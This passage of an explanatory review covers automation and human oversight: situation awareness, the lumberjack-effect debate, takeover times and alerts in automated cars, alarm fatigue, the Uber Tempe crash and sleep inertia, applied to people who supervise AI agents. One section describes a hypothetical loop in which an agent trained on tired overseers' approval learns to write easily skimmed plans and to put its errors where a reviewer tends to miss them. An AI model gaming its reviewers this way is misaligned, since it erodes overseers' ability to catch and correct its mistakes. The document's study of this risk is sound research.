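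In Endsley and Kiris's experiment, awareness was lowest under full automation, and low awareness was associated with slower decisions after the automation failed. Participants could still report the basic facts but had a poorer grasp of what they meant, which is the second of Endsley's three levels of awareness. Intermediate levels of automation reduced awareness less. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the shift from active to passive processing was the most likely cause. Skills don't have time to fade in a short laboratory session, so the result concerns loss of understanding rather than slower losses such as skill fade. Later studies have also found that people with poorer awareness take longer to resume manual control after an automation problem.

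Automation can also mask a fault by compensating for it. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 over the Pacific in the 1980s that gradually lost power in one engine. The autopilot kept correcting for the loss, so the crew did not notice it, whereas a pilot flying by hand would have felt the pull growing. When the autopilot reached its limit, the aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it.

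Operators also trust a system more the longer it runs without a problem. In 1987 the crew of a Northwest Airlines MD-80 tried to take off from Detroit with the wing flaps and slats set wrongly. They relied on an automatic warning to catch that mistake, but the warning system failed, and all but one of the people on board died. According to a presentation published by the National Academies, people who trust a machine in this way look less at the process it is handling and follow its advice without looking at the data behind it.

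People do not always trust a machine less after it fails. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) reviews experiments in which Victor Riley let people choose whether to hand a simple sorting task to a computer. In an experiment with students, between 35% and 50% used the computer, depending on workload, and that share did not drop after it failed. In a follow-up with pilots, a third kept using the computer the whole time it was failing.

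Operators who stop monitoring a reliable system are usually called complacent, which may blame them too much. Gawron describes a NASA study of 40 students who watched an automated system for failures while doing two other tasks by hand. Those who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency did worse at monitoring. But scores on the questionnaire also correlated strongly (0.71) with everyday lapses such as missing signposts, so it may largely pick out inattentive people. In 143 incident reports from US aviation, the most common failure of awareness was not monitoring something, most often because another task had distracted the pilot. When a machine is right nearly all the time, looking at something else is usually a sensible use of attention, but the operator can then miss the machine's rare errors.

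Operators lose skill last, for the reasons Bainbridge gave. This timing matters when choosing a remedy, because a break may restore attention within minutes but cannot restore a skill unused for two years.

### The lumberjack dispute

If all this is right, more automation should improve ordinary work but make failures worse. The psychologist Christopher Wickens and his colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that the higher a tree is, the harder it falls. The tree's height stands for the degree of automation, meaning how much of the work the machine does, from gathering information to acting. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, give the example of a system that guides a surgeon's instruments. A surgeon using a more automated version should be faster and more accurate while it works, but do worse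 when it errs than a surgeon who had less help.

Wickens and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis of 18 studies, in which more automation went with better routine performance and a lighter workload, but also with poorer awareness and worse performance after a failure. They acknowledge that the studies included few real operators in realistic settings.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed nuclear operators in a full-scope simulator, a working replica of a control room. Eight crews of three each completed four scenarios with a computerised procedure system, one by hand and the others at three different degrees of automation, in random order. In each scenario a pressure relief valve stuck open, and the crew had to notice and close a second valve to block the leak. Awareness rose with the degree of automation,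 whereas the lumberjack effect predicts that it falls. The study found no effect of the degree of automation on workload or on how crews handled the failure.

Wickens and colleagues objected that the automation had never failed, because the fault was in the valve and not in the procedure system. They also questioned the measure of awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared the ratings with those of experts. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Wickens and colleagues added that eight crews might be too few to reveal a difference, and that operators had reported more trouble staying in the loop as automation increased, a finding Jamieson and Skraaning had discounted.

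In 2024, Endsley agreed with most of these points but accepted the stuck valve as a fair test, since many real failures begin outside the automation. She added that the crews would have expected a fault after the first scenario, and that the problem is least likely to appear when people follow a checklist with nothing competing for their attention. She argued that the lumberjack effect is a matter of probability, so a few studies without it do not refute it. She also cited a review in which 58% of 26 automation-related airline accidents and incidents involved pilots who were out of the loop or had lost awareness.

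The two researchers had already defended their sceptical conclusions in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), and they did so again. They replied that the crews had to deal with several overlapping disturbances, and that many never found the fix or found it late, even in later scenarios. When the researchers added data from two more scenarios, they still found no effect on response time or performance. They calculated that the larger data set had a 94% chance of detecting an effect, though that figure depends on the assumed size of the effect.

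After that reanalysis, the complaint about sample size is much weaker. The complaint about the awareness measure still stands, because rating importance afterwards is very different from knowing the state of the plant at the time. The airline record shows that experienced crews can lose track of the situation, with terrible results. But accident files don't count the flights on which automation freed a pilot to notice something, so they can't show whether more automation makes losing track more likely. The nuclear study also shares a weakness with most laboratory work. People often miss the first failure and do better on later ones, but most experiments stage several failures in one session.

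The trade-off between automation and awareness is well supported in simple laboratory tasks, and it shows up most in continuous control and when a second task competes for attention. Nobody has shown that each added degree of automation reduces awareness by a predictable amount in professional work. When a working machine calls a person about a problem in the world, the situation is closer to the stuck valve than to a crashing autopilot. The nuclear crews' result is mildly encouraging for such cases, since the machine may help the operator understand the problem it has found.

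### Leaving the operator a real part of the work

The oldest remedy is to automate less than one could. Kaber and Endsley split a task into four functions and listed ten ways of sharing them between person and computer. Five of the ten show the idea:

| Level | Monitors the situation | Works out options | Chooses | Carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
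| Batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
| Decision support | Both | Both | Person | Computer |
| Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

They tested all ten on 30 students, who had to eliminate coloured boxes before the boxes drifted to the centre of a screen. Nobody could clear every box, so players needed a strategy. Students cleared the most boxes when they did the planning and the computer carried out the actions, as in batch processing. They cleared fewer when the computer also helped to work out the options. Students overlooked the most boxes under manual control.

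This was a video game played in ten-minute runs, so the numbers will not transfer to a refinery. The pattern is still useful. A person who plans while the machine executes has to keep thinking about the situation, whereas a person who compares their own options with the machine's has two sets of options to evaluate. For a coding agent, that would mean that the programmer writes the plan, or seriously edits it, and the agent writes the code. The Claude Code users who rejected 39% of plans and almost no commands were already focusing on the plan.

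Intermediate automation gives up some of the machine's speed, and that loss grows as the machine improves. The work left to the person also has to be worth doing. According to *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), automation can harm the whole system if it only makes the operator's load more diffuse. Filling in a log to stay busy is that kind of load. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning questioned whether ladders like the one above help designers of complex systems at all, since the evidence behind them comes mostly from simple tasks. The ladder is probably better used as a list of possible arrangements than as a scale for predicting how aware the operator will be.

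### Automation that adapts

Adaptive automation takes on more work when the operator is overloaded and hands work back when things are quiet, to reduce the risk of boredom and lost skill. *The Effectiveness of Adaptive Automation in Human-Technology Interaction* (Saghafian, Moltubakk et al., 2023) lists four kinds of trigger for a change: a critical event, a drop in the operator's performance, a malfunction, or a bodily signal such as a change in heart or brain activity. The paper distinguishes this from adaptable automation, in which the operator decides how much the machine does.

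The review covers 14 empirical studies, 11 of them about cars or aerospace. Overall performance tended to be better when the machine adjusted the level of automation, but awareness and trust tended to be higher when the operator did. Machine control therefore has a drawback when the operator is needed mainly as a backup, because it tends to leave them less aware. However, operators who control the level change it as little as possible, and they may not notice that they need help until they are too busy to ask for it.

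Adjusting the division of tasks also has drawbacks. Workload peaks when tasks change hands, and frequent changes disrupt the person the system was meant to help. One of the reviewed studies found that neither arrangement could both maximise performance and maintain awareness. Saghafian and colleagues also found that researchers use the basic terms inconsistently, which makes the results hard to combine.

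*Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a review commissioned by the US nuclear regulator, was more positive. It found that adaptive systems generally improved task performance and operators' understanding of the automation. It also found evidence that these systems help operators notice and recover from automation failures, but little research on this, so adaptive automation has been tested least on the moment when someone has to take over. Adaptive systems also worked better when they followed the etiquette of a human crew, for example about when to interrupt.

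### Friction, rest and practice

Another approach is to help the operator supervise without changing the machine. Mitchell and colleagues collect many such measures for people who oversee AI agents, and identify the ones they invented themselves. Most of the measures come from research on other kinds of work, and there is little evidence that they help a person supervise an agent.

Strategic friction means deliberately making a decision harder. The operator may have to record a view before seeing the agent's recommendation, so that it doesn't anchor them, or answer a question such as "what would change your mind?" before approving something important. Experiments with decision aids suggest that such measures reduce overreliance but make people like the systems less. A company that adds friction can expect complaints, and some users will switch it off if they can, just as many have switched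 off permission prompts. Adding friction only at high-stakes moments is less burdensome, but it leaves the operator without recent practice at thinking hard about the agent's work when such a moment comes.

Breaks, rotation and shifts deal with fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues point out that these don't depend on the operator's judgement, which matters because tired people are poor at noticing that they are tired. But rotation reduces awareness. According to Bainbridge, getting a feel for a process takes about as long as a person can stay attentive, so if people simply swap every 30 minutes, hardly anyone is both fresh and informed. Having each newcomer watch alongside the outgoing operator for 15 minutes would fix that, but each half hour of cover would then take 45 minutes of paid time, or 50% more staff. That may be worth it in a control room. Someone supervising an agent alone at a desk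 could more realistically take a break and then carefully review what happened in the meantime.

Of the measures here, only practice without the machine directly targets fading skill. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that overseers regularly do the underlying task unaided, so that someone in the organisation still understands the work. Saghafian and colleagues report that letting operators choose the level of automation also helps them keep manual skills, presumably because they choose to do some of the work themselves. Unaided practice takes time, and when the machine is safer than the person, practising on the real task puts people at risk, which is why airlines use simulators. An organisation that supervises software agents could have its overseers redo old cases, with the agent's answers hidden until they finish.

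### Watching the operator

Cars commonly check that a driver is paying attention in two ways. One is to measure small forces on the steering wheel, which indicate that a hand is holding it. A driver lost in thought passes this check, and so does a weight hung on the rim. The other is to follow the driver's face and eyes with a camera. This works better because the camera can tell whether the driver is looking at the road or at a phone. Drivers have to look at the road to stay aware of it, but a camera can't detect whether they understand what they see. Participants in Endsley and Kiris's experiment had taken in the facts and still understood them poorly.

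Monitoring the operator also helps only if someone or something acts on what it detects. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had a camera pointed at its operator, but the company rarely reviewed the recordings.

Mitchell and colleagues propose monitoring the behaviour of people who supervise software. They suggest testing reviewers with planted errors, recording how long reviews take, and tracking whether reviewers ask for more information as the stakes rise, since a reviewer who has stopped asking questions has probably stopped reviewing. This last measure is new and untested. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that it is surveillance at work, that managers could reuse the data to judge staff, and that reviewers who know the system counts questions can ask pointless ones.

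### Does overseeing wear down the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi make the stronger claim behind these proposals, that "oversight degrades the overseer." They argue that overseeing an agent requires critical judgement, knowledge of the subject, and an up-to-date picture of a long and fast-moving plan. Studies of prolonged AI use report declines in critical thinking, watchfulness and skill, and they consider overseeing an agent the most passive form of such use. They conclude that people get worse at oversight the more they do it, and that those who learn their trade alongside an agent may never acquire the skill.

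Training on human approval can create a feedback loop. Developers commonly train models this way, and judge deployed agents partly by how often users object. A tired overseer will approve a weak plan because its explanation reads smoothly, where an alert one would reject it. If training counts that approval as success, the model learns to write confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. These make the next overseer less careful, and the resulting approvals reinforce the same behavior. This can happen without any developer intending it, because training measures approval rather than the careful, correct work people want. In a worse case, the agent learns which failures a particular person tends to miss and puts its mistakes there.

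Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person is expected to authorise. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. The second objection is that better tools and fuller explanations will solve the problem. They partly accept this, since some of their own remedies are tools. But explanations help only a reader who still has the attention and judgement to use them, wrong explanations can raise trust, and no interface can fix a session that has gone on too long. The third objection is that well-aligned systems will not need oversight. They reply that nobody has yet demonstrated such systems, that current rules require oversight anyway, and that training on people's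 preferences cannot correct a weakness in those preferences.

The reply about adaptation is the least convincing of these. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt their agent more often than new ones, which may be a sign of some adaptation.

There is little direct evidence yet for the central claim. It comes from a position paper with no experiment of its own, and most of the studies the paper cites are about using AI, not overseeing it. One found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, a very different task from approving an agent's actions. The closest evidence comes from interviews and self-reports, in which developers describe feeling remote from code they have to review, or treating an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do. These show that oversight is often poor, but not that it has become worse since the person started overseeing.

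The claim also conflates fatigue within a session with lasting erosion of skill, which needs a different remedy. Some evidence supports fatigue, including the falling catch rate among Anthropic's testers, and rest may reverse it. Oversight would degrade the overseer in a serious sense only if the erosion lasted. To show that, researchers would have to test the same people on tasks without AI before and after several months of supervising agents, and compare them with colleagues who had kept doing the work themselves. Decades of findings about pilots and process operators make erosion plausible, and an organisation need not wait for the trial before scheduling some unaided work.

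The feedback loop is more speculative, and Mitchell and colleagues themselves call it "potential". Developers do train models on human approval, and users do prefer models that agree with them, but nobody has shown that an agent's style shifts as its overseers tire. Mitchell and colleagues propose tracking whether outputs become more confident or easier to skim as signs of fatigue increase, which a company could try now with its own logs. They also note that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other models, which they see as a further reason to doubt that human feedback can correct anything. This trend also weakens the loop they describe, because a tired person's approval has less effect on a model that learns mostly from other models.

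## When and how to alert the operator

Sooner or later the machine has to call its operator, who will often be busy with something else. Researchers have measured what happens next most thoroughly in cars, with drivers who are awake but reading, texting or watching a film. (Waking a sleeping driver takes longer, and the next section deals with it.)

Suppose a car is driving itself and detects a crashed van in its lane, 7 seconds ahead at its current speed. It beeps, and this beep is the takeover request. The driver looks up, puts down a phone, grips the wheel and starts to steer 2.7 seconds after the beep. Those 2.7 seconds are the takeover time. The 7 seconds are the time budget. The 4.3 seconds left over are the takeover buffer, in which the driver has to get round the van. In general:

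time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles on control transitions and found that researchers disagree about when takeover time ends. Some measure it until the driver's hands return to the wheel. Liang and colleagues measure it until the first deliberate input, which experimenters usually define as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal past 10%.

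### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, gives a mean takeover time of 2.72 seconds over 520 cases, with a range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Each case is the average for a group of people under one experimental condition, so the range leaves out the fastest and slowest individuals. The 19.79-second average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, in which participants had no reason to hurry.

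Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time. In experiments comparing long and short time budgets, mean takeover time was 1.35 seconds longer with the long budget. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how fast drivers can take over from how fast they want to. When people have time, they check their mirrors and adjust their seat first. Takeover time therefore depends partly on the budget, so a designer cannot set the budget simply by looking up a takeover time and adding a margin.

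Holding a phone or tablet added 1.33 seconds to takeover time. Drivers were a second faster the second time they had to take over than the first. This is a reason to distrust laboratory averages, because most participants practise, while most real drivers will rarely see a takeover request. Age had no consistent effect. Four manufacturers' records of 1,143 takeovers in real cars give a much shorter average, 1.14 seconds, but the drivers were probably test drivers already watching the road.

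A minority of drivers also take far longer than the averages suggest. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 people read a newspaper or monitor the system in a simulator, then asked them to resume control when there was no emergency. At 70 mph, their times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, according to Eureka Magazine's *takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. The researchers concluded that designers should plan for the range of times rather than the average.

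By a rough calculation, a few drivers would need much longer than average even in an emergency. In one experiment in the review, by Körber and colleagues, young drivers with nothing else to do took 3.32 seconds on average to take over in moderate traffic, with a standard deviation of 1.44 seconds. If individual times follow a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of slow times, about one driver in 45 would need more than 7 seconds. An experiment with a 7-second budget cannot record those times, because the car has already reached the obstacle. Zhang and colleagues note that reported averages leave out people who never reacted, and they decline to recommend any budget as safe based on their data.

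### Working out a budget

Estimates of the buffer come mainly from another study by the same group. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, put 57 people in a simulator on a two-lane motorway at 100 km/h. Seven seconds before a crash site, the car beeped three times and displayed "Please Take Over!" on the windscreen. Each person drove nine scenarios, combining three levels of traffic with three versions of a memory task. Everyone avoided the crash. Denser traffic led to harder braking, sharper steering and a stronger sense of risk, even though the time budget was always seven seconds.

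Drivers did best and felt safest with a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds, and gains levelled off beyond 5. But the time budget was always 7 seconds, so drivers had a 5-second buffer only if they took over within 2. Their better results may therefore have come from the extra time, from being quick to respond, or from having an easy moment to take over. The experiment also could not test buffers longer than 7 seconds.

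The participants generally wanted more time than they got. Those who took over quickly wanted a buffer of about 6.35 seconds, and those who took 3 seconds or more wanted about 5.3, perhaps because the quick ones had reacted in haste. Liang and colleagues propose that a car predict each driver's takeover time and add 6.35 seconds if it is 3 seconds or less, and 5.3 seconds otherwise. Under this rule, a driver with a predicted time of 3.0 seconds gets a budget of 9.35 seconds, and a slightly slower driver gets about a second less. The researchers also fitted a smooth formula to the same answers, which would avoid this jump. No participant drove with an adaptive budget, so whether it helps is still unknown.

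The review arrives at a similar buffer from ten other experiments. Subtracting the measured takeover time from the budget that each experiment recommended leaves 6 seconds on average. At 100 km/h a car covers 27.8 metres a second, so a 6-second buffer gives these budgets:

| Driver | Takeover time | Budget with a 6 s buffer | Distance at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average across the 520 cases | 2.72 s | 8.7 s | 242 m |
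| Slowest in an experiment at 100 km/h with a 10 s budget | 6.7 s | 12.7 s | 353 m |
| Slowest in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment, without time pressure | 25.7 s | 31.7 s | 881 m |

A fixed 7-second budget, the most common choice in research, amounts to 194 metres. It leaves the average driver 4.3 seconds, or 119 metres, after taking over. The driver who needs 6.7 seconds has only 0.3 seconds and 8 metres left, which is too little to be useful. The 25.7-second case exaggerates the problem, since that driver might have hurried if the alert had sounded urgent, but nobody knows by how much. The 6.7-second driver is a realistic worst case for a small experiment, but some drivers on a country's roads are likely to be slower.

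The range of the car's sensors limits how early it can alert the driver. The long-range radar on the Uber test car discussed below reached up to 180 metres, a distance a car covers in 6.5 seconds at 100 km/h. A car with that radar could not give even the average driver 8.7 seconds' notice of a stationary obstacle, though it could announce a motorway exit or mapped roadworks minutes ahead. Mercedes-Benz gives its drivers 10 seconds to take over. Some drivers will not respond in time however much notice they get, so the car also needs a safe way to stop without them.

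Budgets can also be too long. Liang and colleagues propose that outcomes improve as the budget grows past the takeover time, reach a peak and then slowly get worse. When a request comes very early, the driver sees nothing wrong, may take it for a false alarm and may go back to watching a film. The suitable budget also depends on speed. One study found 7 seconds too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h.

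The evidence is much stronger for the rising half of this curve than for the falling half. Liang and colleagues drew the curve from their reading of the literature and have not measured it. One experiment tested budgets from 3 to 60 seconds and found 10 acceptable. There is evidence that safety stops improving beyond some point, but not that it collapses. The falling half mostly reflects reduced comfort and efficiency, and the risk that drivers will dismiss the alert. Older drivers in another study preferred 45 seconds to 15. Giving drivers too much time seems a smaller mistake than giving them too little, provided that the alert explains why it is early.

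### Hands on the wheel come before understanding

Takeover time ends when the driver acts, which can be before the driver understands what is going on. Two of the studies that Liang and colleagues cite found that the time people need to get physically ready hardly changes from one takeover scenario to another, which suggests that this step is close to a reflex. The time to a first deliberate input does change with traffic and with what the driver was doing, because it includes some thinking.

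Shortening the time budget makes people act sooner and drive worse. In a 2013 study by Gold and colleagues, drivers took over after 2.1 seconds when given 5 seconds and after 2.9 seconds when given 7. Even with 7 seconds, their situation awareness was low. Zhang and colleagues found several other studies in which tight time budgets or a heavy mental load produced fast but dangerous responses, with violent braking or steering. They therefore argue that a low average takeover time shouldn't necessarily be a design target.

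A driver can have hands on the wheel and eyes on the hazard and still not understand that they have to act. In the Volvo experiment mentioned earlier, reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel for half an hour. Then the car ahead moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag. Of 76 drivers, 21 hit it while looking at it, although some had received explicit instructions about the system's limits. The drivers who crashed apparently expected the car to deal with it. The system required constant supervision and gave no takeover request, so the result doesn't transfer directly to cars that do give one.

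Drivers also show the gap that Endsley reported between how aware people feel and how aware they are. Downes (2025), in *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*, describes an experiment at Macquarie University in which people using automated driving overestimated their awareness and readiness to respond, and recognised hazards more slowly than people who were driving themselves. A driver's yes to the prompt "Are you ready?" would therefore be weak evidence of readiness. A better sign is behaviour that requires understanding, such as checking the mirror on the side the car is about to move towards.

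### Light, sound and vibration

A light works only if the driver happens to be looking near it. Sound reaches a driver whichever way they face, and vibration in the seat or wheel can reach someone who is wearing headphones. Liang and colleagues' review includes an experiment by Yoon and colleagues that tested every combination on people who were talking on the phone or watching a video. The table gives mean takeover times in seconds:

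| Alert | During a phone conversation | While watching a video |
|---|---|---|
| Light only | 2.56 | 2.42 |
| Vibration only | 2.49 | 2.18 |
| Sound only | 2.32 | 2.23 |
| Light and vibration | 2.15 | 1.88 |
| Sound and vibration | 2.18 | 2.05 |
| Light and sound | 2.11 | 1.97 |
| All three | 2.22 | 1.95 |

Every pair of alert types produced faster responses than any single type, but adding a third type brought no further gain. The best pair was about half a second faster than light alone, and a vehicle at 100 km/h travels some 12 to 15 metres in that time. The pairs differed from one another by at most a fifth of a second, while individual times varied by about a second either way, so the ranking of the pairs means little.

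Zhang and colleagues found a longer delay with light alone, about 1.4 seconds compared with sound or vibration, though this estimate comes from five or fewer studies. The difference from Yoon's figure may be due to where the light was and how absorbed the drivers were. Both results are reasons not to rely on light alone. Once an alert includes sound or vibration, refining it further saves little time. Zhang and colleagues instead recommend preparing and training drivers, and keeping handheld devices out of their hands when a takeover could be urgent. Removing the devices saves up to 1.3 seconds, more than any change to the alert except no longer relying on light alone.

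An alert that indicates where the hazard is, for example by vibrating one side of the seat, did not make people take over faster either. It could still help them respond better in ways that takeover time doesn't measure, since a driver who already knows to look left has less to work out.

### Alerting in stages

A single alert has to interrupt the driver and prompt action at the same time. A two-stage alert separates these functions, with an early signal to get ready and a later one to take over. This uses the time before the hazard becomes urgent, so drivers don't have to act while still working out what the alert means.

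The gap between the two signals of a two-stage alert has to be long enough for drivers to look around but too short for them to become absorbed in their other task again. In a 2025 experiment by J. Zhang and colleagues, summarised by Liang and colleagues, drivers preferred a 7-second gap, which gave them enough awareness and good performance. With a 9-second gap, they paid more attention to their other task. A two-stage alert therefore works only for hazards that the car can predict well in advance.

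Designers can also vary how urgent an alert sounds. Louder, faster sounds generally mean "act now", but urgent alerts can sometimes slow the driver's response. *Your Interface, Your Control* (Gomaa, Engel and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which drivers responded quickly to urgent alerts on straight roads, but on curves they responded more slowly to urgent alerts than to calmer ones.

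Gomaa and colleagues ran two simulator studies, one with 37 people and time budgets of 4, 8 and 12 seconds, and one with 29 people that compared alerts on the windscreen with alerts on a tablet beside the wheel. They recommend longer budgets and windscreen alerts when the surroundings are complicated but not dangerous, and shorter budgets and tablet alerts for hazards in simple surroundings. They timed reactions until the driver pressed a button on the wheel, which measured acknowledgement more than understanding. Matching urgency to the situation seems right, because drivers can't tell which alerts are emergencies if they all sound like one.

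### Why most alarms turn out to be false

Even a very accurate detector will give mostly false alarms if the event it looks for is rare. Suppose a monitor detects 99% of real dangers and raises a false alarm in 1% of harmless moments. If it checks 10,000 moments and only one contains a real danger, it will raise about 100 false alarms and at most one correct one.

- Real alarms: 1 × 0.99 = 0.99
- False alarms: 9,999 × 0.01 = 99.99

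If one moment in 10,000 is dangerous and the system gives a false alarm in 1% of the harmless ones, it will raise about 101 alarms, of which one is real. Perfect detection would barely change that proportion, because nearly all the alarms come from the 9,999 harmless moments. To make half the alarms real, the designer would have to cut the false alarm rate a hundredfold, to 1 in 10,000.

The alarm is still informative, since the chance of danger is about 1% when it sounds, up from 0.01%. When a missed danger would be fatal, a 1% chance may well be worth checking. But about 99 of every 100 alarms are false, and operators learn to expect that. The same arithmetic applies to monitors for AI agents. Anthropic's early classifier missed 17% of overeager actions and wrongly blocked 0.4% of acceptable ones. If one action in 1,000 were overeager (an invented figure), only about one block in six would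 be justified at those error rates.

A second check, like the slower stage that Anthropic added to its classifier, greatly reduces false alarms. If a separate detector with the same accuracy re-examines every alarm, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, about half of the remaining alarms are real. The system then misses roughly 2% of events instead of 1%, and the second check delays each alert. In practice, two sensors are often wrong for the same reason, so the gain is smaller.

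Hospitals have long experience of what happens when alarms are not filtered enough. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm for 461 adults in intensive care. Nurse scientists examined 12,671 alarms for irregular heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false. The more recent *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* reports about 820 alarms per patient per day in adult intensive care, or one every 1.75 minutes, more than 80% of which require no action. Alarms that require no action include accurate ones, such as an alarm for a brief dip that corrects itself, as well as false ones.

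Alarm fatigue is the loss of responsiveness that follows repeated alarms. The international standard for medical alarms, as *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* quotes it, describes a "delayed, inadequate, inappropriate, or absent" response. The US Food and Drug Administration has reported 566 alarm-related patient deaths, according to *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, though it is not possible to tell from that total alone how many involved staff who had stopped responding. It is much harder to prove that a nurse ignored an alarm because of earlier ones than to count alarms.

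Approval fatigue among people who supervise software agents looks like the same problem as alarm fatigue among nurses, except that a nurse can ignore an alarm by doing nothing. An agent usually stops and waits for an answer, so a fatigued programmer still has to respond and may just click "approve".

### What the car in Tempe detected, and when it alerted the operator

A measure that Uber's engineers adopted to deal with false alarms contributed to a death. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car, a modified Volvo driving itself with one operator on board, hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. US crash investigators at the NTSB reconstructed the final seconds from the car's data and cameras in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

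| Seconds before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travels at about 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian; the software classes her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classes her as a bicycle, not on the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classes her as "other", partly in its lane, and plans to steer round her | Looking down |
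| 1.2 | Classes her as a bicycle in its path and recognises an emergency; holds back braking for 1 second, with no alert | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer |
| 0 | Hits the pedestrian at 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

The car detected the woman more than five seconds before the crash but never classed her as a pedestrian. Each time the software changed its classification, it discarded her tracking history and treated her as a new object, so it could not work out that she was walking steadily across the road. It also did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The car had the information that would have justified an early alert, but the software did not combine it.

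Uber had built in the one-second delay because it was concerned that a false alarm could make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay was meant to let the software check the hazard and to give the operator time to take over. A check of this kind, as described above, would have been sensible in many situations, but here it used up five sixths of the time available. If the car could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits when the delay ended, the design called for an alert and a gentle slowdown, not hard braking to soften the impact.

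The reasons for delaying the brakes applied much less to the alert, because false emergency braking can cause a collision while a false beep is a nuisance. Uber's design nevertheless treated the operator as the main protection in an emergency and gave her no signal when the emergency began. About 19 minutes before the crash, on the same trip, the system had disengaged and alerted her, and she took control 3 seconds later. In the emergency, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

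An alert at 1.2 seconds would probably not have saved the pedestrian either. It would have come just before the operator looked up on her own, and she needed about another second to start steering. The failure came earlier, when the software did not recognise a crossing pedestrian for more than four seconds. The Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, the factory system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds. With no response from the driver, it avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, but they suggest that the machine should act first when time is this short.

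The investigators gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause. She had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the console, where she had put her phone. They concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. They also listed Uber's poor safety culture and its failure to guard against complacency as contributing causes. The operator's job was to watch the road without any prompting, so a late alert does not excuse her. But the designers had made a system that depended on constant attention, which people are bad at sustaining, and had given it no timely alert for when that attention lapsed.

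After the crash, Uber let Volvo's warning and braking systems run alongside its own. It also changed its software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, and to apply the maximum allowed braking even when a collision is unavoidable.

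## Recalling a person who has been asleep or away

The operator in Tempe was awake and in the driver's seat, and she only had to look up. Other arrangements rely on someone further away, such as a pilot asleep in a bunk or an engineer on call at home. These people face three problems. Waking leaves them groggy and slow to think (sleep inertia), they don't know what happened while they were gone, and the best options may have disappeared before they arrive. Each problem needs its own remedy, since a clear briefing on the last hour doesn't make a groggy person alert.

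### What waking does to thinking

Nobody knows exactly why sleep inertia occurs. *Morning Sleep Inertia in Alertness and Performance* describes one explanation from a brain-imaging study. Deep parts of the brain such as the brainstem were fully active as soon as people woke, but areas at the front that handle complex thinking took up to 15 minutes to become fully active. If this explanation is right, a person can answer a phone and talk sensibly before they are fit to make a difficult decision.

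In *Duration of sleep inertia*, Fischer, Elmenhorst and colleagues (2023) reviewed 70 studies for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), almost all of them laboratory experiments with healthy volunteers. Sleep inertia slows reactions and causes lapses of attention. In 20 of the 21 studies that compared speed with accuracy, speed suffered at least as much. People seem to protect their accuracy by taking longer, which helps only if they have time. Wertz and colleagues found that people did sums worse straight after eight hours in bed than after 26 hours awake.

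Only two of the 70 studies tested decisions. Bruck and Pisani woke volunteers at night and had them direct the fight against a simulated wildfire. The volunteers performed about half as well as they could for the first three minutes and had mostly recovered after 20 minutes.

Horne and Moseley gave junior reserve officers 15 minutes to plan a response to a surprise attack, on paper, and changed the situation halfway through. Ten officers did this just after 3 a.m., six minutes after waking from three hours' sleep. Ten others did it in the morning, more than an hour after waking from a full night's sleep. Eight of the first group failed, compared with three of the second, and four of the first group could not cope with the change at all. The first group's well-trained skills, such as recognising threats, held up, but they did much worse at using their troops and weapons, using cover, and separating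 relevant information from irrelevant. We can't tell from this comparison how much sleep inertia, short sleep and the time of night each contributed, but anyone called at 3 a.m. is likely to be affected by all three.

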